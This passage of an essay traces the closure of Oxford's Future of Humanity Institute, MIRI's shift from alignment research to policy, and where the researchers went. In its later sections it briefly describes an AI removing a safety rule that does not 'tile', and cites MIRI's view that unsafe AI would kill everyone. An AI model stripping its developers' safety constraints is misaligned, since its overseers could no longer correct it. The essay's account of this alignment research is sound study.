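The pandemic project ran into a similar conflict with academic journals. For one paper, Kulveit's team estimated how much various restrictions reduced the spread of the virus. It also surveyed people about how much they disliked each restriction, for instance by asking them to compare two weeks of closed bars with two months of compulsory masks. A government could have used both sets of figures to choose the measures that did the most good for the least misery. But the survey gave reviewers a lot to object to, so the team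 removed the cost-benefit analysis, and *Science* published the rest. Kulveit and Leech had to give up the more useful version to publish in the more prestigious journal. Oxford's philosophers had no part in this, but they judged work by standards closer to the reviewers' than to FHI's.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in a blog post about Sandberg's report, suggested how such a difference might turn into a quarrel. If a project lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million, it saves an average of 8,000 of the eight billion people now alive, even before counting future generations. A researcher who believes this may find it superfluous, almost perverse, to justify the project by academic standards as well. They may start to ignore academic rituals, and if this goes on long enough, relations with the rest of the university will suffer. Häggström said he had no inside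 knowledge of the institute and was drawing on introspection as an "FHI kind of person", but his guess fits what Ó hÉigeartaigh saw there.

FHI and the Faculty also disagreed about hiring. Bostrom caricatured the Faculty as hiring somebody to teach ancient philosophy, waiting 40 years for that person to retire, and then hiring another. He wanted to recruit quickly as FHI's questions changed. A former member of his team said that FHI once lost a recruit because the Faculty was slow. The Faculty had reasons to be careful, since philosophers were a minority at FHI and the Faculty's members could not easily judge a specialist in biosecurity or machine learning.

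An academic from another Oxford department had the impression that the Faculty's philosophers "didn't have much regard" for FHI. One former member wondered whether they were jealous of its money and fame, but nobody has offered evidence of that. The Global Priorities Institute, whose work looked more like conventional academic philosophy, outlasted FHI in the same Faculty. This suggests that the Faculty could tolerate a young institute that asked very large questions if its methods were familiar.

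### What the dates rule out

Bankman-Fried's fraud and Bostrom's email cannot explain why FHI and the Faculty had fallen out by 2020, because the freeze was about two years old when both came to light. The scandals may have hastened the end, and some press coverage of the closure dwelt on scandal. Ough mentions a Guardian article that went through the various scandals of effective altruism under a headline about an "Elon Musk-backed philosopher".

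The other explanations are largely compatible. The Faculty may have been slow and unsympathetic while FHI was careless and badly led, and each problem would have made the other worse. Despite his criticism of Bostrom, Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks Oxford also behaved very badly at times. He compares the later years to a failing marriage, in which each side saw whatever the other did in the worst light.

The Faculty does not seem to have simply set out to destroy a successful institute. The friction began long before the freeze, FHI's own people admit to having caused some of it, and the Faculty kept granting occasional exceptions to the hiring ban. FHI does not seem solely to blame either. A few missing risk assessments are a poor reason to ban an institute from raising money, and the philosopher Richard Chappell called such a ban "extremely unusual" in the discussion of Sandberg's report.

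FHI's growth is probably the missing part of the explanation. Before 2018 the Faculty could tolerate a small institute that ignored its procedures. The new grant meant dozens of appointments, many in fields the Faculty did not understand, under a director who seldom talked to it. A faculty in that position might well stop all new hiring and fundraising until it felt it had regained control, whether or not it disliked FHI. This would fit the dates better than malice or misconduct alone, but it is a guess about what the Faculty was thinking.

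Nearly all the evidence comes from people who worked at FHI. Their criticisms of the institute are more reliable than their complaints about the Faculty, since most of them had little to gain by criticizing FHI. The complaints may be just as true, but there is no account from the Faculty to check them against.

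## Why did MIRI give up most of its technical research?

Nobody outside MIRI made it stop doing technical research. Its leaders gave up on their main project in 2020 and spent two years looking for a better one. In 2023 they found, to their surprise, that politicians and the public would listen to warnings about AI. In January 2024 MIRI announced that policy and communication would probably take priority over research. MIRI also set out its earlier strategies in that announcement:

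- 2000 to about 2003: build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible.
- From about 2003: work out how to make such an AI safe.
- About 2006 to 2012: build communities interested in existential risk and clear thinking.
- 2013 to 2016: pursue agent foundations and help alignment research get started elsewhere.
- 2017 to 2020: pursue new alignment research that relied more on engineering.
- 2021 and 2022: look for a new plan.
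- From 2023: put policy and public communication first.

The history was less orderly than the list, because a small agent-foundations team kept working alongside the engineers after 2017. But MIRI was used to changing course. Malo Bourgon, the chief executive who wrote the announcement, thought MIRI should "ditch" any belief or strategy that turned out to be wrong.

### The research directions of 2017

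Soares became MIRI's executive director in May 2015 (Krakovna 2015, *MIRI's New Executive Director*). Two years later, the senior staff decided that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can, was more likely to arrive soon than they had thought. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* cited growing funding and excitement in AI research. The staff responded by expanding MIRI's own research.

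Soares, Yudkowsky and their colleague Benya Fallenstein each had ideas for new work. Engineers build most modern AI by gradient descent, a procedure that gradually adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until it performs well. The resulting systems are capable, but nobody designs their inner workings, and MIRI thought that a very capable system of this kind would be too opaque to align. It wanted another way of building AI that would be about as widely useful as gradient descent and transparent from the start, though not necessarily as fast or as cheap. According to MIRI's *2018 Update*, the staff tested their ideas by writing software, much of it in Haskell, a programming language with close ties to mathematical logic.

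Soares described the purpose of the research as "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. He gave the example of a child who learns that eight plus infinity is still infinity, subtracts infinity from both sides, and concludes that eight equals zero. The best mathematicians of 1700 were almost as confused, but an undergraduate today can avoid the mistake because Georg Cantor and others worked out coherent concepts of infinity. Soares thought researchers were similarly confused about what it means to "aim" a powerful AI at a goal, and would have to resolve that confusion before they could make one safe.

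Agent foundations had needed an unusual kind of mathematician, but good software engineers could contribute to the new work. MIRI therefore set out to hire about ten research staff in two years, most of them engineers. According to the *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017), their work might help to save the world by showing in advance which kinds of AI were easiest to understand. A careful and well-intentioned project could then use one of those kinds to build an AI with only the abilities it needed. That AI would carry out the few scientific and engineering tasks needed to end the risk of somebody else's AI destroying the world, so that humanity could take its time over everything else.

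The plan had several weaknesses. MIRI did not think any existing project was careful enough to carry it out, and it warned donors that calling the research experimental meant "most things tried don't work". MIRI was more confident a year later, in 2018, when Soares wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon" and that MIRI's comparative advantage was in research, not outreach.

### Research behind closed doors

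In November 2018 MIRI also announced that its research would be "closed by default". It would keep results inside the organisation unless it decided to release them, usually because it expected a particular benefit to safety. Axios (2018), in *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, called this "the most extreme reaction" it had seen to the debate over how open AI researchers should be.

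MIRI mainly worried that a better understanding of alignment might also help people build more powerful AI. Soares compared two pieces of mathematics. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, so that the user knows how large the error can be. It makes calculations safer but no faster, so a discovery like it would be safe to publish. The people who invented machine learning relied on probability theory, even though it cannot by itself recognise a cat in a photograph. Soares could not tell beforehand whether MIRI's discoveries would be more like interval arithmetic or probability theory.

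Soares also argued that secrecy helped people think. MIRI's researchers had noticed themselves avoiding ideas that might prove dangerous. They reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone had agreed to share nothing, because they could have an idea first and worry about publishing it later. He thought outsiders would lose little, since few of them had any use for half-finished ideas.

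MIRI expected secrecy to have substantial drawbacks. It would be harder to recruit and assess researchers and to raise money, and MIRI would get less outside criticism. When the work failed, secrecy also kept other people from learning much from it. The forum post *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* complains that in some areas nobody really knew what MIRI had tried or why it had not worked. Much later, in the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a MIRI employee argued that critics slightly exaggerated the policy's effect, and that it was not the reason MIRI published no complete list of its work. But outsiders still could not judge the 2017 project for themselves.

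### From expansion to failure

MIRI almost reached its hiring target. By December 2019 it had added eight research staff in two years, and a ninth was about to start, which would bring the team to 20. It planned to hire about ten more by the end of 2021. Soares admitted that progress had been slower than he expected, but he felt less confused every week and thought exciting results would come reasonably soon.

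A year later MIRI published his verdict that the project had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, whether the problem was too hard, or whether the theory behind it was wrong. Some staff left, some tried to rescue parts of the work, and others moved on to different experiments.

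Soares explained this abrupt change by the deadline he thought alignment researchers faced. If AGI might arrive soon, he reasoned, work that goes too slowly is worth abandoning even if it might eventually succeed. The pandemic may have sped up the decision. Many of the researchers had moved to quieter places outside the city, where they lived and worked in small groups. MIRI reported that they tested the most important questions sooner and changed direction more often, and that the end of the 2017 project was the biggest of these changes.

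Meanwhile, Scott Garrabrant and Vanessa Kosoy were publishing mathematical work on agents, which MIRI considered its most interesting public research of 2020. MIRI's leaders gave up on their own favourite project first, and its failure did not involve most of the other research.

### Two years of regrouping

In 2021 and 2022 MIRI looked for a more promising plan, argued with other alignment researchers and wrote up its views. It also continued some of the older research on a smaller scale. Yudkowsky wrote in late 2021 that the situation looked "incredibly grim" and that he could not see a way out through hard work alone.

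MIRI made one more attempt at new research in September 2022, when Soares began loosely supervising a small team of mostly junior researchers. Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon (2023) discussed how it went in *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience*, an online conversation that other team members later joined. (Bird Concept and Raemon are forum names.) The team first studied the "sharp left turn", Soares's idea that an AI's abilities might suddenly extend far beyond what it learned in training while its good behaviour did not. It then moved to more basic questions about how an ideal agent pursues goals.

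Jeremy Gillen, one of the researchers, gave the example of looking for a simple model of an agent that could learn more about the world without changing what its goal meant. He represented the agent's beliefs as a network of variables linked by probabilities. The agent could replace one part of the network with something more detailed while keeping the variables that defined its goal. Peter Barnett pointed out that this agent seemed unable to plan to gather evidence. Fixing this required the agent to predict its own future planning, which brought the team back to the question of how an agent can reason about its own later reasoning, which MIRI had studied for years. Gillen thought more clearly afterwards, but he had found nothing that was new to other people.

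Thomas Kwa was disappointed with the results. He blamed the team's inexperience, Soares's unusual methods and the difficulty of communicating with him. The team talked to Soares for about four hours a day, but only one week in every six. Soares also kept most of his detailed ideas from the researchers, in case the ideas helped somebody build more powerful AI, and they needed his permission to share what he did tell them. When they finally discussed the project with an experienced researcher from outside the team, he found enough problems that Kwa would have left sooner if he had heard them earlier. MIRI had predicted in 2018 that secrecy would deprive it of this kind of criticism.

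Gillen disagreed with much of this. He had learned more in six months than in any other part of his life, and he found the secrecy basically reasonable. But he called the project a failure by the standard of solving any part of alignment. Barnett's view lay between the two. By the time of the conversation in September 2023, he was wondering whether the technical problem was too hard and whether they should "just do communications and politics instead".

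### The change of leadership

Bourgon, who had run MIRI's daily business for years, began to take over from Soares as CEO on a trial basis in February 2023, and the change became official in June. Duleba (2023), MIRI's new communications manager, announced the change that October in *Announcing MIRI's new CEO and leadership team* and added that technical research was no longer the top priority. Soares, who became president, wrote that morale had been low in recent years and that he had not seen many hopeful paths, but that growing awareness of AI had opened political possibilities that Bourgon was better placed to use.

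In the comments on the announcement, Bourgon explained that Soares and Yudkowsky had lost hope in the research they had been most optimistic about and had found nothing to replace it. He thought it had been hard on MIRI to have its chief executive and its founder both show their despair so openly.

Control over research became more divided, because Yudkowsky, Soares and Bourgon each had a budget separate from what MIRI funded as an organisation. But Yudkowsky and Soares both believed that people should not attempt alignment with their present mental abilities and should first find ways to make humans more intelligent, so they were unlikely to start another large alignment programme.

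Lisa Thiergart, a computer scientist who had joined that year, became research manager. She wrote online that Soares was not managing any staff and that new researchers would report to her by default. MIRI had made these changes after people who had worked with him described difficult experiences. Thiergart also wrote that he cared deeply about his colleagues.

MIRI's leaders lost hope in technical research well before they became hopeful about policy. According to a staff member in the discussion of Duleba's announcement, MIRI was already calling for a stop to AGI development by December 2022, mostly because it had no better ideas, and became more optimistic about policy only during 2023.

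### The argument for an international halt

The announcement of January 2024 set three objectives. MIRI would try to make an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI more likely, explain its views to a broad audience in support of that aim, and continue some research. The reasoning comes to roughly this:

1. AI more capable than people may be only a few years away.
2. Alignment research is moving too slowly to make such AI safe in time, and unsafe AI of this kind would probably kill everyone.
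3. The public and governments have become more willing to listen to warnings about extinction.
4. An international halt is therefore a better hope than alignment research, and MIRI should put most of its effort into policy and communication.

MIRI thought its policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but more likely to than any other plan it knew of. If governments would not agree to a halt, it wanted them at least to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop a dangerous project or the whole field later.

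MIRI's old and new plans both aimed to end the danger from unsafe AI. In 2017 it had hoped that a careful project would do this by using a safe AI of its own. Now it hoped that governments would do it by agreement, which would not require solving alignment first.

### How soon?

In autumn 2023 MIRI asked most of its researchers when they expected AGI, using a definition from the forecasting site Metaculus. The median answer was nine years and the mean was 14.6, raised considerably by one person who said 52. MIRI did not publish the number of respondents, but without that answer the mean would be 10.4 years if ten people took part and 12.6 if 20 did.

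So a typical MIRI researcher expected AGI in about 2032, nine years away, and half of those polled expected it to take at least that long. This would be alarmingly soon for anyone who thinks AGI will probably kill everyone, but it does not show that research was pointless, because nine years is more than twice as long as MIRI gave its 2017 project.

Short timelines are also a problem for diplomacy. Governments would have to accept that the danger was real, negotiate an agreement and find a way to enforce it, with no more time than the researchers had. In 2017, the belief that AGI might come sooner led MIRI to expand its research. By 2024, a similar belief was part of the case for cutting it back, so the decision to cut back must have depended on other premises.

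A halt does have the advantage of postponing the day somebody builds a dangerous AI. Half an alignment theory may be worth nothing on that day, and a ten-year halt would give researchers ten more years to finish it. Even a small chance of a halt is therefore valuable, provided that somebody is still doing the research when it comes.

### Had alignment research failed, or only MIRI's?

MIRI's decision rested mainly on its claim that alignment research was moving too slowly, which was also the claim that drew the most criticism. MIRI had good evidence that its own favourite project had failed, but its view of everyone else's work depended much more on its theory of the problem. In both 2020 and 2024, it thought that most of the field either worked on side issues or assumed the central difficulties away, so it was not simply projecting its own disappointment onto others. But if its theory of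 the problem was wrong, it could have misjudged both its own project and other people's.

In the discussion below MIRI's announcement, one commenter feared something like this. The commenter estimated that only about ten to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, and that many of them shared the same basic concepts. In the late 19th century, physicists spent decades looking for the ether, the substance they thought carried light. Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had many of the ideas behind special relativity but did not take the last step because they would not give up their old ideas of space and time. A problem can look hopeless merely because people have the wrong concepts, and someone like Einstein, Newton or Darwin may then make very sudden progress. The commenter concluded that the field needed more people with different starting points, and regretted the growing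 push towards policy.

MIRI had already partly granted this in its announcement, where Bourgon wrote that a breakthrough, if one came, would probably come from an unexpected direction. But he did not think anyone should count on it. The historical examples do not show how often to expect such breakthroughs, since we remember Einstein and forget the problems on which nobody made progress. They are a good reason to keep supporting unusual researchers, but not to expect an answer by 2032.

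Kwa suggested another way MIRI might have been wrong about the field. After his year with Soares, he was most excited by interpretability (working out what happens inside a neural network) and control (preventing an AI from doing harm even if it is not aligned), and he had seen much good recent work in both. He suspected that alignment needed more data rather than better theory, as biology had when X-ray images helped reveal the structure of DNA. A reader of *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* defended early conceptual work, and Kwa changed his mind about one of his supporting examples. Still, his enthusiasm shows that someone could consider MIRI's last project a failure and be more hopeful about alignment research than MIRI was.

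Another commenter on the January announcement had been arguing with MIRI since 2011. The commenter recalled that MIRI had then been overconfident that it could solve alignment quickly, and thought it was now probably overconfident that alignment was hard. The commenter put the chance that misaligned AI would ruin the future at about 50%, and the chance of ruin even if alignment succeeded at another 50%. The combined risk of 75% seemed to the commenter more than enough to justify a pause. A MIRI staff member replied that some colleagues were much more optimistic than Soares. But the staff member would have been much less keen on government intervention without the premise that nobody would solve alignment in time.

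This exchange separates two questions that MIRI had answered together: whether to seek a halt and whether alignment research could succeed. Someone who favours a halt but thinks alignment research has a fair chance would want to pursue both. Only someone with very little hope for the research, or with a particular talent for politics, has a strong reason to give it up to work on a halt.

One commenter wrote that MIRI's "giving up" had demoralised young people who might otherwise have worked on the problem. Another, who had also found it demoralising, replied that people should do what they think works, and should not keep others trying by pretending to believe in a plan. That seems right about MIRI's honesty, but discouraging those young people was still a loss if they could have succeeded.

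### A more receptive public

MIRI had more direct evidence that people were willing to listen. In March 2023 *TIME* published an article by Yudkowsky that called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, the long computations that produce the most powerful AI models. It was the most viewed page on the magazine's website for a week. Stewart, who had recently joined the communications team, wrote in MIRI's newsletter that the article also led to worried questions at a White House press briefing. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. At a Senate forum that Bourgon attended, Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, opened by asking everyone to estimate the chance of doom.

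MIRI's staff were used to people in the technology industry dismissing their arguments, and had wrongly assumed that the general public would too. Many of them had also long believed that talking about how powerful AI might become would only encourage people to build it faster. By 2023 companies were investing so heavily in AI that staying silent no longer seemed useful.

All of this shows that politicians and the public were paying attention, but not that any government was prepared to stop its own companies. The company heads who signed the extinction statement were themselves building ever more powerful AI. MIRI had reason to think people would listen to its message, but much less reason to think this would lead to a treaty.

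One commenter also worried that if MIRI told everyone alignment was extremely hard, and researchers then seemed to make progress, people might stop listening to MIRI's other warnings, even if the progress turned out to be an illusion. Another participant answered that MIRI should say what it believed, and that people should trust it less if it turned out to be wrong.

### What was MIRI good at?

MIRI had written in 2018 that its comparative advantage lay in research. Thiergart thought it still did, and MIRI published her dissent in a footnote to its announcement. She agreed that communication and policy could help in the short term, but expected MIRI to achieve more through research in the longer term. She wanted research that would help people regulate AI, such as how to measure whether a system meets a safety standard. She thought the world lacked strong technical arguments, ideally backed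 by experiments, that could persuade government scientists, regulators and the managers of AI companies. She expected more from these people than from new regulation in the next one to three years.

Some of her colleagues' remarks support her. One staff member wrote in late 2023 that direct discussions with policymakers were "pretty far outside of our area of expertise". Another explained that answering journalists' most common questions, such as why people could not just unplug a dangerous AI, did not require a researcher. If so, MIRI's researchers had no special advantage in answering them. However, Yudkowsky could get an article into *TIME* and give a TED talk, and few alignment researchers had such an audience. That is a stronger reason for Yudkowsky to give more interviews than for the whole organisation to change direction.

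MIRI adopted much of Thiergart's proposal. In April 2024 it was recruiting for a technical governance team, which began with her and Barnett. The team was to study how rules for AI could work in practice, and it planned to examine AI companies' safety policies, answer governments' requests for comment and advise policymakers. MIRI hoped to have five to eight people on the team by the end of the year.

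MIRI cut back its alignment research during 2024. In January it still spoke of expanding the research team and continuing its alignment programmes. By May, when it published its communications strategy (MIRI, 2024), it was putting policy, communication and technical governance ahead of technical alignment research. It parted with the agent-foundations team later that year. In December, a member of its communications team wrote in reply to a forum post by Roko that MIRI still did some alignment research, "though much less than before".

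## What happened to the researchers?

MIRI parted with its agent-foundations team at the end of June 2024, about eleven weeks after Oxford closed FHI. Most of FHI's researchers had already left by then as their contracts expired. Nearly all of the best-known people from both institutes have continued to work on AI or the long-term future. Those who did the most abstract mathematics had the most trouble finding funding for it.

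### Four years of departures at FHI

FHI had about 40 staff just before the pandemic, but by June 2022 it had shrunk back to its 2017 size. Sandberg writes that the institute lost some of its lead researchers and "especially the promising and diverse cohort of junior researchers" because of the freeze on hiring and fundraising.

Most of the junior researchers would have left anyway, since FHI usually extended only about 30% of first contracts. Research scholars knew from their first day that the post lasted two years. Several junior researchers spent time on secondment in government, advising on technology policy, so they had somewhere to go next. Sandberg says that the researchers who left after one contract have "gone on to great things".

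The freeze probably harmed people who never worked at FHI more than those who did. At its peak size and usual turnover, the institute would have hired about 11 people a year. That comes to nearly 40 jobs between late 2020 and April 2024, minus the exceptions the Faculty allowed, though it's impossible to know who would have been hired.

The people who stayed longest lived with uncertainty. "We were in this weird limbo for ages," Lewis Hammond told Ough. In March 2024, a university IT worker interrupted Hammond at his desk in Trajan House, told him that FHI was closing down, and said he would need to return his computer. The closure was no surprise, because the Faculty had announced a few months earlier that it would not renew the remaining contracts. Hammond said he wasn't surprised to hear it from "the IT guy" either, since that seemed to him typical of how people were communicating by then.

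After Hammond and his colleagues moved out, university staff forbade the other organisations in the building to use the empty room. Ord arranged a farewell at a pub, the Holly Bush, which former staff call FHI's wake. In his eulogy he called the institute's death "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes, but he added that FHI had lasted far longer than the three years its first grant covered.

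### What the law gave them

Oxford did not sack FHI's staff in the everyday sense, but under UK law, letting a fixed-term contract expire without renewing it counts as dismissal. According to the UK government's guidance on fixed-term contracts, employees with at least two years' service have redundancy rights and can challenge an unfair dismissal, so the employer needs a fair reason for not renewing. After four years on successive fixed-term contracts, an employee normally becomes permanent, unless the employer has a good business reason to keep the job temporary.

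These rights gave FHI's researchers little power to stay. An employer that no longer wants the work done usually has a fair reason not to renew a contract, and Oxford was closing the whole institute. Statutory redundancy pay is also low. Employees get one week's pay for each full year they worked between the ages of 22 and 40, and in April 2024 a week's pay was capped at £700 for this calculation. A 35-year-old with three years at FHI would have been entitled to £2,100. Older staff with long service would have received more, since the rate rises to a week and a half's pay from the age of 41.

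MIRI's staff had even less protection. In California, as in almost every US state, an employer can end a job that has no fixed term at any time and without giving a fair reason, unless doing so breaks a specific law, such as the ban on discrimination. Federal law does not require severance pay. Americans who lose their jobs often lose their health insurance too, whereas a researcher who lost a job in Oxford could still use the National Health Service. Abram Demski had worked full-time on MIRI's agent-foundations team since 2017. When he later sought funding for a year of independent research in *Understanding Trust*, his budget included $19,200 for health insurance for himself and one dependent.

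### Earlier departures from MIRI

Other researchers had left MIRI before the agent-foundations team did. When MIRI's main project of 2017 failed in 2020, it announced that some staff were leaving because it was moving away from "lines they were particularly suited for". It did not say who or how many. MIRI had recruited many of its engineers for this project only a year or two before, so some of them must have lost their jobs because they were suited to the work it was dropping.

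The small team that worked under Soares from September 2022 left a much fuller record, in the conversation published by Bird Concept and colleagues. The first members were Vivek Hebbar, Peter Barnett and Thomas Kwa, and James Lucassen, Thomas Larsen and Jeremy Gillen joined in 2023. Kwa joined because Hebbar impressed him, and he hoped that Hebbar's collaboration with Soares might lead to something exceptional.

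In March 2023 Kwa cut his hours to a quarter of full-time, because the project was not producing enough concrete problems to work on. He had asked Soares which other research he would approve of, and they had come up with two ideas. One was to build a transparent program that could work out what a pronoun refers to when doing so requires common sense. The other was to study how neural networks change the style of a text or picture while keeping its content. Kwa worked on them on and off for some months but made little progress. When he went back for advice, Soares said he had never been very excited about either. Barnett also thought the team had often lost months on work that Soares did not consider promising.

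Soares read the beginning of the conversation and some of the replies, and thought they left out how the arrangement had started. As he remembered it, Hebbar had asked him to mentor a group of friends. Soares was happy to give them money but reluctant to give much of his time, so they settled on occasional attention, a compromise nobody liked. Soares said of Kwa's side projects that if he had seen a way to solve alignment with experiments on a small language model, he would have been doing them himself.

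The two accounts are mostly compatible. The team members had risked a year of their careers to learn from Soares, and he had never promised them a mentor's full attention. Even Kwa, the most critical of them, said they would have done no better without Soares, since the purpose of the project was to learn how he thinks.

Barnett, who had considered turning to politics, stayed at MIRI and helped start its technical governance team. Gillen kept working on agent foundations and was still publishing on it in 2026. Kwa changed fields because he wanted projects where he could see sooner whether he was making progress. According to METR's *Thomas Kwa*, he did interpretability research through MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors, and then joined the technical staff of METR, which tests what AI systems can do. ML Anthology's *Kwa, Thomas* lists him as the first author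 of METR's 2025 paper on long software tasks. The researchers measured how long various tasks take a skilled person, then worked out how long a task can be before an AI model fails half the time. This has become one of the best-known ways of tracking AI progress.

### "Parting ways" or "eliminated"?

MIRI wrote in its June 2024 newsletter that Scott Garrabrant and the rest of the agent-foundations team would be "parting ways with MIRI to continue their work as independent researchers". Demski (2024) wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had "eliminated" the team and that he had been out of a job for a little over a month.

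Demski's word makes it clearer who made the decision. "Parting ways" could describe researchers who wanted to leave, and "independent researcher" sounds like a job, although Demski was not yet being paid for the work. But MIRI was open about what had happened. It explained in the same newsletter that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up and sponsored the team, no longer expected this kind of work to produce significant results in time. It also praised the team's "stellar work".

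MIRI's leaders considered at least two ways of keeping the team. They could give it a different research focus, or make it an independent group under MIRI's fiscal sponsorship. In fiscal sponsorship, an established nonprofit holds the money and handles the administration for a group that has no legal status of its own. MIRI already had a similar arrangement with AI Impacts, a project on the future of AI that had grown out of work at FHI. Donors who believed in agent foundations could have given money to MIRI for that purpose alone, and MIRI would have passed it on to the researchers without having to spend its own funds or agree with their plans.

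MIRI did not explain in the newsletter why it rejected this option, except to say that parting ways "made the most sense". Readers asked about it on the forum LessWrong, where MIRI (2024) also posted the newsletter. One was surprised that an organisation campaigning for a halt would not at least host the research that the halt was supposed to make time for, and asked, "Do we know how Garrabrant, Demski, et al. are going to eat??" A MIRI staff member replied that they were personally glad the field of agent foundations existed, but that MIRI's leaders did not have enough hope in it to keep supporting it. MIRI still sponsored some other alignment research.

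This explains why MIRI would not fund the team, but it is a weaker reason for refusing to be the team's fiscal sponsor, which would have meant holding other people's money for it. Sponsorship takes some administrative work, and MIRI may not have wanted its name on research it had given up on, but nobody at MIRI publicly gave either reason.

Two commenters also saw advantages in a clean break from MIRI. One had drafted an open letter against MIRI's decision, but changed their mind after talking to the team. They thought that in its own organisation the team could raise money, manage itself and choose its research freely, instead of being "crammed into an org which was not hopeful about their work". The other thought the researchers might find it easier to get grants from people who disagreed with MIRI's politics. Both arguments depended on the team soon having somewhere else to work.

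Demski said that the decision process took up much of his research time in the first half of 2024, and job and grant applications took up more after that. At FHI, the university had refused to discuss the institute's future with the staff while Bostrom was suspended. MIRI's researchers were heard, but the process took months of their work and did not save the team.

### Looking for a new home

The commenter who had drafted the open letter spent several weeks helping the team look for a fiscal sponsor and plan an organisation. At first this seemed likely to work for most of the team, though they had not agreed on a leader or a research agenda. Another commenter thought they should not try to agree on these, and that an umbrella organisation for people with separate projects would be a better start.

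The umbrella organisation was set up as AFFINE (Agent Foundations Field Network). It applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a major funder of work on existential risk, on behalf of several former MIRI researchers. A commenter later wrote that AFFINE received only fairly small amounts and that the researchers went back to applying separately. The commenter also complained that agent foundations still had no institutional home.

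Demski also applied to SFF himself, and to the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to individuals. SFF gave him $10,000 early on but then turned down his main application. The Long-Term Future Fund had not given him a definite answer when he wrote *Understanding Trust* in late 2024.

Demski had more success raising money from readers. In August he started a page on Patreon, a website where people pledge monthly payments, and asked his followers to support his research. They told him he was asking for too little. One pointed out that even at his most expensive level, he would need hundreds of supporters to earn a normal salary. He added higher levels, and somebody promptly signed up for $500 a month. By the end of the year he was receiving about $2,000 a month.

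That was a sixth of what Demski thought he needed. He estimated he could earn at least $100 an hour in another job and decided to ask for 60% of that, or $124,800 a year. Health insurance brought his budget to $144,000. He thought he could manage on about $100,000, and a private donor offered him that much. They then spent about six months, and some money on lawyers, finding a suitable way to transfer the funds. They eventually used Manifund, a website through which donors fund individual projects.

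Demski (2026) wrote in *Understanding Trust project update* that by January 2026 grants and donations had covered his research for 2025 and 2026, and that he was asking for money for 2027. MATS listed him that year as an independent researcher and mentor. He had become an independent researcher, as MIRI had said he would, but only after months without an income from research, and without knowing who would pay him two years later.

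### Where FHI's senior people went

FHI's senior researchers seem to have had an easier time. When Ough caught up with them in late 2024, Ord was working on AI governance at the Oxford Martin School, which James Martin had also funded. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, was still writing about AI governance and strategy. Sandberg had joined the new Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research and was about to publish *Grand Futures*, a very long book on what the laws of physics would allow an advanced civilisation to do.

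Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician who had joined FHI in 2011 to work on AI safety, had co-founded a start-up that hoped to build safe AI and was its chief mathematician. In 2020, while he was at FHI, MIRI also listed him as a research associate and included his papers in its review of the year.

Bostrom was promoting *Deep Utopia*, a book about what people would do with their lives if superintelligent AI turned out well. He thought it might be his last book because he did not expect to have time to write another before AGI arrived. He has since worked at the Macrostrategy Research Initiative. In 2026 he gave a talk in Oxford for the discussion programme on technology and superintelligence in which Sandberg and Ord were involved.

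Hammond's research also continued after the closure. He studies what happens when many AI systems interact on behalf of owners with different aims. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*, a 2026 call for research proposals, cites a 2025 paper by Hammond and colleagues for the point that making each system safe on its own is not enough.

It helped that these researchers had published under their own names for years on subjects that were becoming more popular. By 2024, universities, companies and governments wanted people who knew about AI governance, which FHI had worked on when few others did. Ough also found former FHI staff at the leading AI companies, think tanks and government agencies. One of them, Jan Leike, had helped develop the standard method for training chatbots on human feedback, then led alignment work at OpenAI before moving to Anthropic.

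The careers of a dozen prominent people give too cheerful a picture of what happened to everyone else, because journalists look up the people who have done well. Someone who left FHI in 2022 for a job outside the field probably has no web page that mentions the institute. Sandberg does not say where the junior researchers went, and he may well have lost touch with the less successful ones. Operations staff are even harder to trace because their names are not on papers. Ough interviewed Tanya Singh about the strain of running FHI but does not say what she did next.

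### The research that continued

FHI had always meant to hand its subjects over to other people, so much of its research could continue without it. Agent foundations was in greater danger because MIRI had started the field and employed many of the people in it.

Some of the work came close to ending, including Demski's own research on "tiling", which grew out of the old question of whether an agent that rewrites itself will keep its goals. A property tiles if an agent that has it will not choose to rewrite itself, or build a successor, in a way that loses the property. If a developer gives an AI a safety rule that does not tile, the AI will remove the rule as soon as it gets the chance, so the developer has to make sure it never gets that chance.

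Updateless decision theory, a well-known theory of rational choice, does tile, but the simple proof requires the agent to know exactly what its successor will do in every situation, which is impossible if the successor is cleverer. Demski wants a proof that covers the kind of trust people have in a chess program. They can't predict its moves, but they expect it to win because they know its goal and that it plays well.

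This requires a theory of how to be uncertain about things one could in principle work out. MIRI developed one, called logical induction, in its agent-foundations years. Sam Eisenstat, another researcher, used it to prove a limited tiling result. In late 2024 Demski thought he was close to a better result, and he hoped to base it on unpublished work with the researcher Martín Soto.

Demski has since written two papers on the subject. In the first, he and two of his students assumed that only some actions change the agent itself, and that the effects of those actions are certain. But an agent could also damage its own computer by accident, so in the second paper Demski gave every action some chance of disrupting the agent's reasoning. He calls this an incremental improvement.

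When he wrote *Understanding Trust*, Demski knew of nobody else still working on tiling, apart from the students he was about to take on. Four students worked with him in the spring of 2025, and they kept meeting weekly afterwards. But he admits that progress has been slow and that research this abstract often takes decades to find an application. Anyone who expects superintelligence within a few years therefore has a reason to fund other work.

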